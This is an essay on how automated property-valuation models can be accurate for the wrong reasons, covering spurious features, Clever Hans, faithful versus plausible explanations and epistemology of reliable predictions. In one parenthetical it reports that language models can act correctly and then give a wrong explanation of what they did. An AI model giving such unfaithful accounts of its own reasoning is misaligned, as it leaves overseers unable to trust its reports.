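# When an appraisal model is right for the wrong reason: how to find out which inputs drive a prediction

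## What an appraisal model does and how it can be right for the wrong reason

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates a property's market value from data, without an appraiser judging the individual case. The data describe the property (floor area, age, condition), its location, and the sale prices of other properties in the same market. Mortgage lenders, tax authorities and estate agents use AVMs, as do homeowners who want a rough figure for their own home. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), whose members are mostly government officials who value property for taxation, gives professional guidance on building and testing AVMs in its *Standard on Automated Valuation Models (AVMs)* (2018).

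An appraisal model can price a house accurately while relying on something that doesn't affect the house's value. The usual accuracy tests often miss this because of how the model gets its prices.

### Learning prices from past sales

The raw material is a table of past sales. Each row is a house, each column is a feature (one input to the model), and a final column holds the sale price. IAAO divides the developer's work into specification, which means choosing the features and the general form of the formula, and calibration, which means finding the numbers that make the formula fit. In the simplest form the estimate is a sum:

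estimated price = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …

The Xs are the features of the house and the bs are the numbers to find, usually called coefficients or weights. A computer works out the formula's estimate for every house in the table, subtracts it from the sale price, squares the difference and adds up the squares. It then looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible. The program sets the price of a square metre at whatever figure fits the sales best, without anyone entering it, and has no information about what the columns mean.

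A formula with many weights can closely fit the sales in the table and still do badly on other houses, because it has fitted the quirks of particular sales. Developers therefore calibrate the model on one part of the table, the training data, and hold back another part, the test data or holdout sample, to measure the error. Often they also set aside validation data for choosing between versions of the model. Kucklick (2022), in *Visual Interpretability of Image-based Real Estate Appraisal*, randomly assigned 80% of the records of about 62,000 Philadelphia houses to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.

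When sales are split at random into training and test sets, the test houses come from the same streets, years and estate agents as the training houses. The test will reveal whether a model has memorised individual sales, but not whether it relies on a coincidence present throughout the data.

### Measuring the error

The absolute percentage error for a house is the size of the gap between the estimate and the sale price, as a percentage of the sale price. An estimate of 330 for a house that sold for 300 is off by 10%, and so is an estimate of 270. Developers most often summarise these errors across the test set in two ways. The median absolute error is the middle value when the errors are sorted by size. The share within 10% is the proportion of houses whose estimate was within 10% of the sale price.

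If five test houses have errors of 1, 3, 6, 12 and 40%, the median error is 6% and the share within 10% is 60%. The mean, which a few large errors can dominate, is 12.4%. IAAO considers it an advantage of the median that outliers have little influence on it, but this can also hide large errors. If the 40% error grew to 400%, neither the median nor the share within 10% would change. IAAO also warns that these summary statistics do not give the accuracy of any individual estimate. They also contain no information about which features produced the estimate.

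### Readable formulas and black boxes

The traditional appraisal model is a hedonic regression, which treats the price of a house as the sum of what buyers pay for each of its characteristics. It might add an amount for each square metre and for a garage, and subtract an amount for each year of age. Anyone with the coefficients can redo the valuation by hand and see how much each characteristic contributed. The analyst can also check the coefficients against common sense. If extra floor area has a negative price, IAAO tells the modeller to change the specification.

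A neural network has no such price list. It passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. This lets the effect of one feature depend on the others, so an extra bedroom can add more to the predicted price in one district than in the next. This flexibility often makes predictions more accurate. In *Explaining drivers of housing prices with nonlinear hedonic regressions*, Wan, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) compared a linear regression with a neural network on house sales around Baltimore and found the network more accurate. They add that many analysts still use linear models, largely because they see machine learning as a black box.

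A user can see the model's inputs and output, and the developer can print every weight. But nobody can read the weights and say how the model got from the inputs to the output, because no single weight corresponds to the price of a garage. IAAO lists this among the weaknesses of neural networks because, without a definable structure, the value is harder to explain and support.

A readable formula can also contain a black box. Kucklick trained a network to estimate a home's value from a photograph of its exterior, then added that estimate as a feature in an ordinary hedonic regression. The regression's coefficient shows how much weight the estimate gets, but not how the network produced it. Adding the estimate reduced the mean absolute error from $18,533 to $17,894 with the better of two network designs, on homes with an average value of about $81,000, but did not reduce it with the other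 design. The targets were official appraisals, so these errors measure distance from another estimate, not from sale prices. Kucklick's image maps suggested that the network responded to greenery and the building's condition, which an appraiser might sensibly consider too. All the pictures came from Bing Maps, so the network could not use an estate agency's logo to distinguish between homes, as a model trained on agents' own photographs might.

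### Three models that fit the same sales

A toy example shows what could go wrong. All prices are in thousands of dollars. Half the houses in a set of past sales have 100 square metres, carry no agency watermark on their photographs, and sold for 300. The other half have 200 square metres, carry a watermark, and sold for 500. Write A for the area and B for the watermark, with B = 1 if there is one and 0 if there is none. Three models fit every sale exactly:

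- Size = 100 + 2A
- Watermark = 300 + 200B
- Mixed = 200 + A + 100B

All three have a median absolute error of zero and place 100% of their estimates within 10%, on the training data and on any test data drawn from the same kind of houses. Their estimates differ only for houses that break the pattern.

| House | Worth | Size | Watermark | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m², no watermark | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
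| 200 m², watermark | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 200 m², no watermark | 500 | 500 | 300 | 400 |

There are infinitely many such models. In every past sale A equals 100 + 100B, so any weighted average of Size and Watermark fits as well as either. Mixed is the average with equal weights. Calibration alone gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so which one it produces depends on details of the software. Analysts who use hedonic regression know this problem as multicollinearity, meaning that the features are correlated with each other. IAAO warns that undetected multicollinearity can produce improper coefficients, and advises leaving out highly correlated features or using them with caution. The past sales don't show which feature to leave out, so the analyst has to know that buyers pay for space, not for a logo in the corner of a picture.

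The watermark is a spurious feature, meaning it correlates with the right price in the data at hand but is not an acceptable reason for that price. A shortcut is a way of predicting that relies on a spurious feature and works only while the correlation holds. Watermark is entirely a shortcut, and Mixed is half shortcut. Both are fully readable formulas, so transparency does not prevent shortcuts, though it makes them easy to spot.

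A few exceptions in the test data may not reveal that a model relies on the wrong input. Suppose 100 test houses include 50 small ones, 45 large ones with a watermark and five large ones without, all sold for what they are worth. The Watermark model misprices those last five by 40% each, but its median absolute error is still zero, and 95% of its estimates fall within 10% of the sale price. The model looks excellent unless somebody checks those five houses separately.

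Exceptions in the training data do more to narrow the choice. One large house without a watermark would single out Size here, because only Size would still fit every sale exactly. But if the recorded floor areas in real sales contain mistakes, the watermark carries some information about true size that the area column lacks, and calibration will leave some weight on the watermark.

### The horse and the copyright tag

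The standard example of this failure long predates machine learning. In Berlin in 1904, a Mr von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, recognise musical notes and know the calendar. That September, a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, spent two long sessions looking for secret signals and reported that there were none. The commission had also tried a few questions whose answers the questioner did not know. Hans did somewhat worse on these, but not badly enough to change the members' minds.

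Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then ran that test properly. His book *Clever Hans* (1911) describes how he showed the horse cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the card. Hans gave the right answer 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could have known the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 on the same kind of problem when the questioners knew the total.

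So the answers came from the people. To find out how, Pfungst put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. The signal was a head movement. Hans started tapping when the questioner bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up slightly at the right number. None of the questioners knew they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

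Removing an input shows whether a prediction depends on it only if the input is completely removed. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, it was unclear in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had managed to peer round the edge, and 72% of his answers in those trials were right. If Pfungst had counted the unclear trials as "not seen", just over half of the "not seen" answers would have been right, and the obvious conclusion would have been that Hans did not need to see anyone.

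Machine-learning researchers borrowed the horse's name, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates Clever Hans behaviour with the use of a shortcut. The best-known case, now a historical one, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two programs that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher-vector classifier, a type that deep networks had already largely replaced. They did about equally well on horses. The Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.45 out of 100 and the deep network 81.60 on average precision, a measure of how well a program ranks the horse pictures above the rest.

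Heatmaps showed which pixels mattered most to each program. For the deep network, they were on the horse and rider. For the Fisher-vector classifier, they were in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's copyright tag. In a test much like Pfungst's on the horse, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the classifier no longer found a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier found a horse. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

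A tag on a fifth of the pictures cannot account for the whole score, though retellings tend to leave this out. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into groups, they found that the classifier also responded to hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and in some pictures to the horse and rider. The same model can therefore have a good basis for some answers and not for others. The deep network also had a flaw. To recognise aeroplanes, it had come to rely partly on the padding added at the edges of pictures to make them square, which was mostly plain blue in the aeroplane pictures.

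Newer models still have this problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by using markers that differed between hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia patients than others. The paper attributes such cases partly to neural networks' tendency to rely on the simplest feature that works. For a network that reads photographs, a logo of fixed shape is surely simpler than the size of a house. The paper adds that nobody notices the problem in time because validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so the score stays high until the model is used on cases from somewhere else.

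### Wrong, lucky, and right through a shortcut

The Watermark model is wrong when it values the large house without a watermark at 300. This failure is the easiest to deal with because the sale price will reveal it.

A single answer can also be right by luck. Suppose a clerk enters 100 square metres for a house that has 200, and the house has such bad subsidence that it is worth only 300. The Size model returns 300 because the typing error and the model's failure to account for subsidence cancel out. The next house with the same typing error will probably get a wrong price. Hans also gave lucky answers. Pfungst noticed that the horse tended to tap three times whatever the question, so a correct "3" was very weak evidence that he knew the answer. Repeated tests expose this kind of luck, as they did when the horse's score fell to 8%.

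The Watermark model, by contrast, consistently gets the price of ordinary houses right, and not by accident. The agency's logo presumably appears on large houses for a reason, perhaps because the agency takes on only expensive properties, and the model will keep its perfect score as long as that continues. Testing it on more houses of the same kind only makes it look better. Whether such reliably correct answers still lack something is close to a question philosophers have long debated about lucky truths. The practical risk is that if the agency starts to accept small flats, or drops the logo, the estimates will each be wrong by 200, all in the same direction. In a real AVM, the doubtful input is more likely to be something like the seller's asking price, which is much more plausibly relevant than a watermark.

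### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the owner of a large house with a watermark asks why the Watermark model put it at 500, and is told that the house has 200 square metres. This explanation is false, because the model's formula doesn't use floor area. Yet no appraiser would object to it, since the floor area is correct, large houses do cost more, and the explanation mentions no spurious feature.

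An explanation is plausible if it names the inputs a reader expects, and faithful if it names the inputs the model used. For the Watermark model, the faithful explanation is "because the photographs carry an agency's logo", even though that sounds absurd. A faithful explanation of the Mixed model has to name both floor area and the logo. One that names only floor area is half true, which may make it harder to catch. A reviewer who checks explanations only for improper inputs will pass the Watermark model along with the Size model.

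Checking that the explanation fits the model's outputs does not help much. The rule "100 plus 2 per square metre" reproduces every price that the Watermark model gives on ordinary houses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar criticism of a recent tool that describes a language model's internal states in English. The tool's developers score a description by whether a second program can rebuild the internal state from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information for that and still be wrong about what the state does. On their account, an explanation is faithful when it assigns a state the role that the state actually plays in producing the output.

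This happens to people too. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had turned down. The reasons sounded plausible, and the experimenters knew they did not explain the original choice only because they had a separate record of it.

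The separate check for the Watermark model changes only the recorded area of the large house, from 200 square metres to 100. With the watermark still in place, the model returns 500 again.

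## Whether a reliable answer also needs a good reason

Suppose a lender can use either the Size model or the Watermark model, and both have priced every house correctly so far. A sceptic could fairly ask what the lender would lose by choosing Watermark, since the lender gets correct prices and the borrower gets the same loan either way. Unless the bad reason does some harm, objecting to it seems fussy.

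### When a good track record is enough

Reliabilism, a well-known theory in philosophy, supports the sceptic. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one with a high probability of producing true beliefs. This explains why people may believe a thermometer without knowing how it works. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that the theory fits machine learning well. If someone believes whatever a model outputs, their chance of being right is the model's accuracy over the relevant range of cases. So if an AVM puts 95% of its estimates within 10% of the sale price, a lender has good grounds to believe that the next estimate is that close, whatever formula the model uses.

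*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) develops a version of reliabilism for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. It aims to show that a calculation can provide knowledge even when no person can follow all of it. The paper names four sources of reliability, which *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) describes as they apply to learned models. Developers verify and validate the model with formal methods and benchmarks, test it in varied settings, review its history of successes and failures in use, and ask whether the relevant experts trust it. For an AVM, that could mean a holdout test, further tests in other towns and years, a comparison of old estimates with later sale prices, and the opinion of appraisers who know the district. None of these checks requires anyone to know which features produced an estimate.

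Krishnan, another philosopher, argued in 2020 that people can justify using a model without seeing inside it. According to Grote and colleagues, she makes two exceptions. One is public trust, because the public tends to think that a model's inner logic matters. The other is scientific discovery, where the inner logic may suggest hypotheses. Grote and colleagues doubt the second exception, since a hypothesis has to be tested in later research wherever it came from. Some reliabilists add that evidence of a strange input matters only if the input makes the model less reliable in practice. They can still worry about the watermark, but only because it may lead to errors later.

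For reliabilists, however, justification depends on how reliable the model is where people use it, and Vandenburgh notes that this is often lower than its accuracy on curated test data. Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues summarise, argues that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the case at hand, as long as their range is wide enough to show that the answer is no accident. In the earlier example of 100 test houses, the Watermark model gets 95% of all the houses right, but 0% of the large ones without a logo. To decide which figure applies to a particular house, the lender needs some idea of which differences between houses matter, which is close to asking which features are good reasons for a price.

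Grote and colleagues raise a related problem for computational reliabilism. A record of proper use and the trust of experts matter only if the profession has settled standards for using such models. But in medicine and criminal justice, the arrival of the models has unsettled those standards.

Low error can also be the wrong measure of a prediction. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) compared two predictions of a robotic arm's elbow angle while a person operated the arm. Both were meant to estimate a weighted sum of future angles, with a horizon of about 2.5 seconds. One rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The other only tracked the current angle, yet it had lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy alone doesn't make a prediction knowledge. A reliabilist might reply that they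 used the wrong score, because a controller for an artificial limb needs advance warning, which a better score would have rewarded. That seems right, but Kearney and Pilarski found the problem by examining how each prediction behaved, not by measuring its error.

### Justified, true and still lucky

Until 1963, most philosophers who studied knowledge took it to be justified true belief. That year, Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one of them, Smith is applying for a job. He has counted ten coins in a rival's pocket, and the president of the company has told him that the rival will be hired. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in their pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. He had good grounds for his belief, but it was true only by luck, so it seems wrong to say that he knew it.

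Some kinds of luck do not prevent knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of a bank teller who recognises a robber as the bank's president because his mask slips for a moment. She is lucky to get this evidence, but her belief is not true by accident given what she saw, so she knows who the robber is. An appraiser who finds an accurate floor plan by chance is in the same position. Luck rules out knowledge when, as in Smith's case, the evidence leads to a true belief only by accident.

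Vandenburgh uses a simpler case from Bertrand Russell. Someone glances at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and the time happens to be 8:14. The person has good grounds for the belief because clocks are usually reliable, but this clock would have shown 8:14 at any other time of day.

Vandenburgh argues that a reliable model can leave its users in a similar position, with justified true beliefs that are not knowledge, but he sees an important difference in where the luck lies. Reading a clock is a good method, and the bad luck comes from the surroundings, because this particular clock has broken. When a model relies on the wrong feature, the luck is in the method itself. His example is a model that detects Covid partly from the space above the patient's shoulders in a chest x-ray. The Watermark model is likewise working as calibrated when it prices a house by its logo, and every correct price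 depends on which clients an estate agency happens to accept.

He therefore finds a closer parallel in an imaginary court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Anyone who blamed Blue Bus after every such crash would be right far more often than wrong. Yet a court with only this figure should keep looking for a witness, because the company's market share has no direct bearing on who caused this crash. Some models may offer little more than a similar statistic. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its outputs are unrelated to who is ill. An AVM that assumes no house has subsidence could be right just as often.

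Vandenburgh next appeals to a principle, accepted by many philosophers, that people should stop investigating a claim and act on it only when they know it is true. If so, a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. The sceptic should probably resist this principle, because a lender doesn't need to know that a house is worth 500. It can lend less than the estimate to allow for error, and spread the remaining risk over thousands of loans. The principle is much more convincing when the Blue Bus company faces a verdict or a homeowner faces a tax bill, because neither can spread the risk of error over thousands of cases. Grote and colleagues also leave open whether philosophers' conditions for knowledge fit with good statistical practice.

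### Could the price easily have been wrong?

The watermark may be better evidence than the Blue Bus comparison suggests. The company's market share would have been 80% whichever bus had crashed. But if the agency refuses small houses, the logo would not have been there had this house been small. To capture the difference, Vandenburgh uses the safety condition, which several philosophers have proposed as a requirement for knowledge.

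A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Philosophers usually express this in terms of possible worlds, which are ways that things might have been. A belief is safe if it is true in every world very similar to the actual one where the person still holds it. The belief about the stopped clock is not safe, because a person who looked a minute later would still have believed that it was 8:14. Blaming Blue Bus is not safe either, because another company's bus could easily have caused the crash and the accuser would still have blamed Blue Bus.

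When people believe whatever a model outputs, the nearby worlds that matter are those in which the model gives the same output. Suppose Watermark correctly values a large house with watermarked photographs at 500. Because the model ignores size, the lender would also have believed that a house of 100 square metres with watermarked photographs was worth 500, when it would have been worth only 300.

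The estimate of 500 is unsafe if this small house is a nearby possibility, which depends on the agency. If the agency sometimes takes on a small flat, or its software stamps the logo on every picture that passes through the office, the lender could easily have believed that a house worth 300 was worth 500. The estimate is then unsafe even though it is correct. If the agency has never accepted a small house and has no plans to, the mistake is a remote possibility and the estimate may well be safe.

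Watermark returns 300 for the large house without a watermark, so that house matters for the model's low estimates but has no direct bearing on whether an estimate of 500 is safe. Among the 100 test houses, Watermark returns 500 for 45 and is right every time. It returns 300 for the other 55 and is right for 50 of them. The remaining 5 are large houses worth 500, so when Watermark returns 300, the chance that the house is really worth 500 is 5 in 55, or about 9%.

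Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold, but he doesn't say where the threshold should be. With a threshold of 5%, every estimate of 300 is unsafe, including the 50 that are correct, but with a threshold of 10% they are all safe. So the same model may be safe for expensive houses and unsafe for cheap ones.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker form of the condition, which requires the belief to be true only in the overwhelming majority of nearby worlds. Models can meet this form more easily because it allows for some mistakes, which they always make. But it also implies that people with lottery tickets can know before the draw that they will lose, which many philosophers reject.

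Using an irrelevant input doesn't always make a model unsafe. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to work out whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is either 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. If x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. If x is 0, z is 0. The model uses y but is always right. Similarly, an appraisal model could take the Size estimate, add 10 if there is a watermark, and round to the nearest hundred. Inspecting the calculation would show that the model uses the watermark, but the watermark never changes the price of a house of 100 or 200 square metres.

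A belief can also be safe without a good reason behind it. The encyclopedia describes a counterexample by Avram Hiller and Ram Neta, in which Smith has misleading evidence that her friend Jones owns a Ford. She infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy, though she has no evidence about Brown's musical career. Jones has sold the Ford, but Brown has no talent, so Smith's conclusion is true and could not easily have been false. Her evidence still led her to the truth only by luck. A lender who trusts the Watermark model without knowing anything about the agency is in much the same position as Smith. If the agency refuses every small house, the lender's belief is safe, but the lender doesn't know what makes it safe.

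This creates a difficulty for Vandenburgh, who wants safety to explain why models should use the right features. He says a model that identifies gulls by the water behind them is unsafe because it would also call a warbler in front of water a gull, even if that combination is rare enough for the model to be very reliable. But when he discusses changes in the data, he counts only those that are likely enough where people use the model. By that standard, the gull model is safe wherever warblers keep away from water. The second standard fits the definition of safety better, because whether a prediction "could easily have been false" has to depend on what could easily have happened. Under that standard, though, safety can't rule out a shortcut whose correlation is dependable enough.

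### Credit for a lucky forecast

*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from Gettier's job candidate and argues for the stricter view that a prediction should not count as right if it comes true for the wrong reason. Its main example is a fencer who predicts that she will win a bout to 15 touches. She loses the first 14, then wins because the referee disqualifies her opponent for brutality. Her prediction came true, but she had expected to win by fencing better.

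The post then reverses the score, so that the fencer wins the first 14 touches before her opponent throws his mask across the hall and is disqualified. The post argues against giving her even partial credit, though some credit seems natural because she would almost certainly have won anyway. Its reason is that rewarding the spirit of a prediction lets intuition indirectly influence how predictions are judged. The fencer should have predicted separately that she would win the bout and that she would score more points. An appraiser can similarly write down the floor area and condition behind a valuation, so that others can check them separately.

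Several people who replied to the post thought it judged forecasts by the wrong standard. They thought a forecast is good if it gives the probability that the evidence supported at the time, and that the outcome is only weak evidence of what that probability was. Someone who won money by betting on the fencer who lost 14 touches can still admit to having backed the wrong athlete. In the reversed case, the 14 touches she won are better evidence than the disqualification, and they suggest that the forecast was good. That seems fairer than giving the forecast no credit.

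One commenter applied this to Gettier's example. Suppose Smith is 90% sure that his rival will get the job and 90% sure that the rival has ten coins. Then there is an 81% chance that both are true. There is also a 10% chance that someone else gets the job, and if that person has an even chance of having ten coins, this adds another 5%. So Smith should be 86% sure that whoever gets the job has ten coins. He turned out to be right because someone else with ten coins got the job, which had only a 5% chance, but 86% was still a reasonable figure, and asking whether he "knew" adds little.

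The replies also contain a distinction that is useful for valuations, between how well someone uses evidence and how diligently they looked for it. We judge the first by comparing the forecast with what they knew at the time, and the second by comparing it with what they would have known after a reasonable search. A lender who has seen only the Watermark model's perfect record is entitled to be confident in its prices. But if testing the model on a few large houses without logos would have taken only an afternoon, the lender can be well calibrated and still negligent.

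Another commenter imagines a person who feels sicker the more unlikely an option is, and who makes good decisions by avoiding the options that cause nausea. Nausea is an odd reason for a decision but a dependable one, so the commenter calls it a useful heuristic, not a Gettier case. The sceptic would also call the watermark a useful heuristic.

### If the correlation never breaks

Critics of the Watermark model could be objecting that its prices are fragile, that sellers can game it, or that it gives the homeowner no proper reason for its price. To see which of these objections is about the bad reason itself, we can assume the sceptic's best case, in which large houses and the logo always go together.

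If the logo always goes with large houses, the complaint about fragility disappears, because the prices are never wrong. But past sales can't show that the correlation will last, so someone has to find out why it holds. Grote and colleagues warn that people often know too little about causes to tell whether relying on a correlation makes a model more or less robust. For a lender choosing between models with equal records, a bad reason is therefore evidence of future errors. A reliabilist can agree with all of this. Fragility is an argument for better testing and perhaps for the Size model, but it doesn't show that a price needs a good reason as well as being reliably right.

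Knowing which features a model uses can matter even when the correlation holds. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that the opacity of medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens their performance on new cases or the decisions clinicians make with them. The second concern applies to appraisers too. Before adding value for a new roof, an appraiser needs to know whether the model's estimate already includes it. This is a reason to find out which features the model uses, but not necessarily a reason to object to them.

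The same assumption rules out gaming, since a seller can game the model only by breaking the correlation. But the possibility of gaming also makes the assumption hard to believe. Once sellers find out about the watermark, the owner of a small flat can paste a logo onto the photographs and raise the estimate from 300 to 500. Vandenburgh points to research on how people change their behaviour when they know how an algorithm works, which can make the algorithm less accurate. Using the Watermark model therefore gives people a motive to break the correlation it depends on. Sellers could also cheat the Size model by overstating the floor area, but a surveyor can measure the house, and an owner who actually adds 100 square metres has made it more valuable.

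Still, a model doesn't have to withstand every conceivable trick, only those that are likely where people use it. As Vandenburgh says, people can mistake a painted mule for a zebra and still recognise zebras where nobody is painting mules. Lenders can also reduce the risk by controlling the inputs, for example by taking their own photographs.

The homeowner's claim to a reason is different, because it doesn't depend on any future mistake. The law has begun to recognise such claims. A Canadian bill of 2022, for example, would have required organisations to give people affected by an automated decision the "reasons or principal factors" behind it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that the usual technical response doesn't meet this demand. Developers leave the black box in place and fit a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. They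 then read the explanation off the imitation. Babic and Cohen compare this to a clerk who has to explain why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school-leaving certificate in prison, and tells the prisoner that the lack of one was the reason. It fits the data, but so might a good behaviour record, or even a blue T-shirt. (Language models can do much the same, acting correctly and then giving a wrong explanation.)

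Babic and Cohen's main example is an imaginary law school that selects students by test score and undergraduate grades. A neural network makes 6 mistakes on 150 applicants, compared with 9 for a simple linear formula. To explain the network's decisions, the school fits a straight line to its curved boundary between acceptance and rejection. The line is accurate for average applicants, but not for someone with a very high test score of 175. By that line she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. The school could fit a new line near her case, but then it would be giving different applicants different rules, which Babic and Cohen call insincere. That part of their criticism seems too strong. If the boundary is curved, grades really do count for more in some places than in others, and an applicant can learn something true from a line that is accurate near her case.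 The more serious problem is that an explanation can fit her result without showing what produced it.

Some legal scholars think this is enough. Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank that refuses a loan has to show that the decision was justified, and can do so with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if that wasn't the actual reason for the refusal. On this view, the Watermark lender could tell the homeowner that the house has 200 square metres and give no further explanation.

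Babic and Cohen reply that people use explanations to decide what to do next. They imagine one pilot following another. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but says that the gap between them was too wide, the follower will be unprepared the next time they meet cloud, and they may collide. Similarly, a homeowner who hears that floor area determined the price may build an extension and find that Watermark's estimate stays the same. This harm is serious, but it happens because the homeowner has changed the area without changing the logo, so it is another case of the fragility complaint. If the agency put its logo on every house that became large enough, the false explanation would still be good advice.

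Their other argument applies even if the correlation always holds. A judge might give Black defendants longer sentences out of racism but always cite their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse could be a legitimate reason in any single case, and only a comparison with the judge's other cases would show that white defendants without remorse get shorter sentences. If decision-makers may offer any acceptable reason, nobody can hold them to account for the real one. Babic and Cohen accept that courts can't demand perfect sincerity from judges, who may not know their own motives. They see no such excuse for algorithms, because developers can often use a model simple enough for people to read.

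They therefore want simple, readable models to be the default, but not a legal requirement in every case, because a black box is sometimes more accurate. For decisions such as who receives a donated organ, they would consider giving up some accuracy so that patients can see the actual reasons for a decision and appeal against it. A tax authority that values people's homes has a similar duty to explain its valuations, while a lender privately checking its portfolio has much less of one.

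A readable model can still be open to the homeowner's complaint, however. With Watermark, an official could tell the owner the true reason for the price in one sentence. The owner could still object that an agency's logo is no basis for a tax bill, even if using the logo has never produced a wrong bill.

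## Deciding which inputs may count, with the asking price as the test case

The homeowner who objects to a tax bill based on a logo assumes that some facts about a house can justify a price and others can't. Most people would agree that the logo can't. They would be more divided about the postcode, and companies that build and test AVMs openly disagree about the asking price.

### Why no method can label a feature spurious by itself

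In the Mixed model, 200 + A + 100B, A is the floor area and B is 1 if the photographs carry an agency's watermark. Suppose a perfect explanation method attributes 100 of the 500 predicted for a large house to B. If B instead meant that the house has a garage, and every number in the table stayed the same, calibration would produce the same formula and prices, and the method would still attribute 100 to B. Yet nobody would call a garage spurious. The two cases differ only in what B means, which the table doesn't record. A person therefore has to decide which contributions are acceptable, because the method can only measure their size.

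Testing whether each feature's relation to price stays the same across many towns and years is useful, but this statistical test alone can't define which features are good reasons for a price. It would catch the watermark if one of the towns had a less choosy agency. But it would probably also flag air conditioning, which is a good reason for a price in both Phoenix and Seattle, though it presumably adds more in Phoenix. It would also miss a prejudice that buyers share everywhere, because that prejudice would have a stable effect on price and still be a bad reason.

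Whether an input may count also depends on what the valuation is for, because an input that serves one purpose can defeat another. Brookings (2023), a research institute, distinguishes AVMs that inform lending decisions from those that companies such as Zillow and Redfin run on public websites, where many buyers use them to decide what to offer. A lender wants to know what it could recover if the borrower stopped paying, while a tax authority needs figures that treat neighbours alike.

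### Four questions to put to each input

1. Would changing it change what buyers pay for the house?
2. Will its link to price hold where people use the model?
3. Will it be available there?
4. Is its use permitted?

We can answer the question about buyers by imagining a change to the thing an input describes, not just to the record of it. Buyers will pay more for a house with an extra 100 square metres, but not for one with an extra watermark on its photographs. An input that buyers don't pay for can still be useful as a sign of something they do pay for. The price a house sold for five years ago probably doesn't make anyone pay more today, but it may reflect a good view or a damp cellar that no column records. The Zestimate, the home valuation model of the US property website Zillow, includes prior sale prices. The watermark is also a sign of something buyers pay for, floor area, but the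 table already records that.

A sign is only as reliable as its connection to the price. A model that learned to judge a building's condition from agents' photographs, taken with wide lenses in good light, may misjudge the same building from a surveyor's snapshots. The building's condition still matters to buyers, but it looks different in the new photographs.

Leakage occurs when a model is tested with information about the answer that it won't have in use. The simplest example is a column filled in after the sale, such as the transfer tax. A model could divide the tax by the tax rate and get every test price exactly right, but it couldn't price an unsold house this way because no tax has been recorded yet.

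Developers can easily overlook leakage because every house in a table of past sales was for sale, and nearly all had an asking price, photographs and an agent's description. Most houses in a town have none of these at any given moment. Holding back part of the table for testing doesn't help, since those houses were for sale too. A missing input can also go unnoticed and cause errors. A large house that isn't on the market has no agency photographs, so a careless developer will record B = 0, and the Watermark model will undervalue the house.

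An input can pass every other test and still be forbidden. The race of the neighbours would be available as data, might predict prices steadily, and would even affect what buyers pay where they are prejudiced. But a lender is not allowed to use it to value houses. The law firm Mintz explains in *Six Agencies Finalize Rule on Safeguards for AI Real Estate Valuation Models* (Mintz, 2024) that US regulators now also require quality controls, partly to guard against discriminatory effects.

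| Input | Changes what buyers pay? | Link holds in use? | Available in use? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Yes | Yes, if people measure it the same way | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode | The location does, the code doesn't | Usually, until the district changes | Yes | Depends on what it stands in for |
| Photographs | Depends what is in them | Only with similar photographs | Often not for unlisted homes | Usually |
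| Watermark | No | Only while the agency keeps its habits | Only for homes the agency is selling | Probably, for want of a rule against it |
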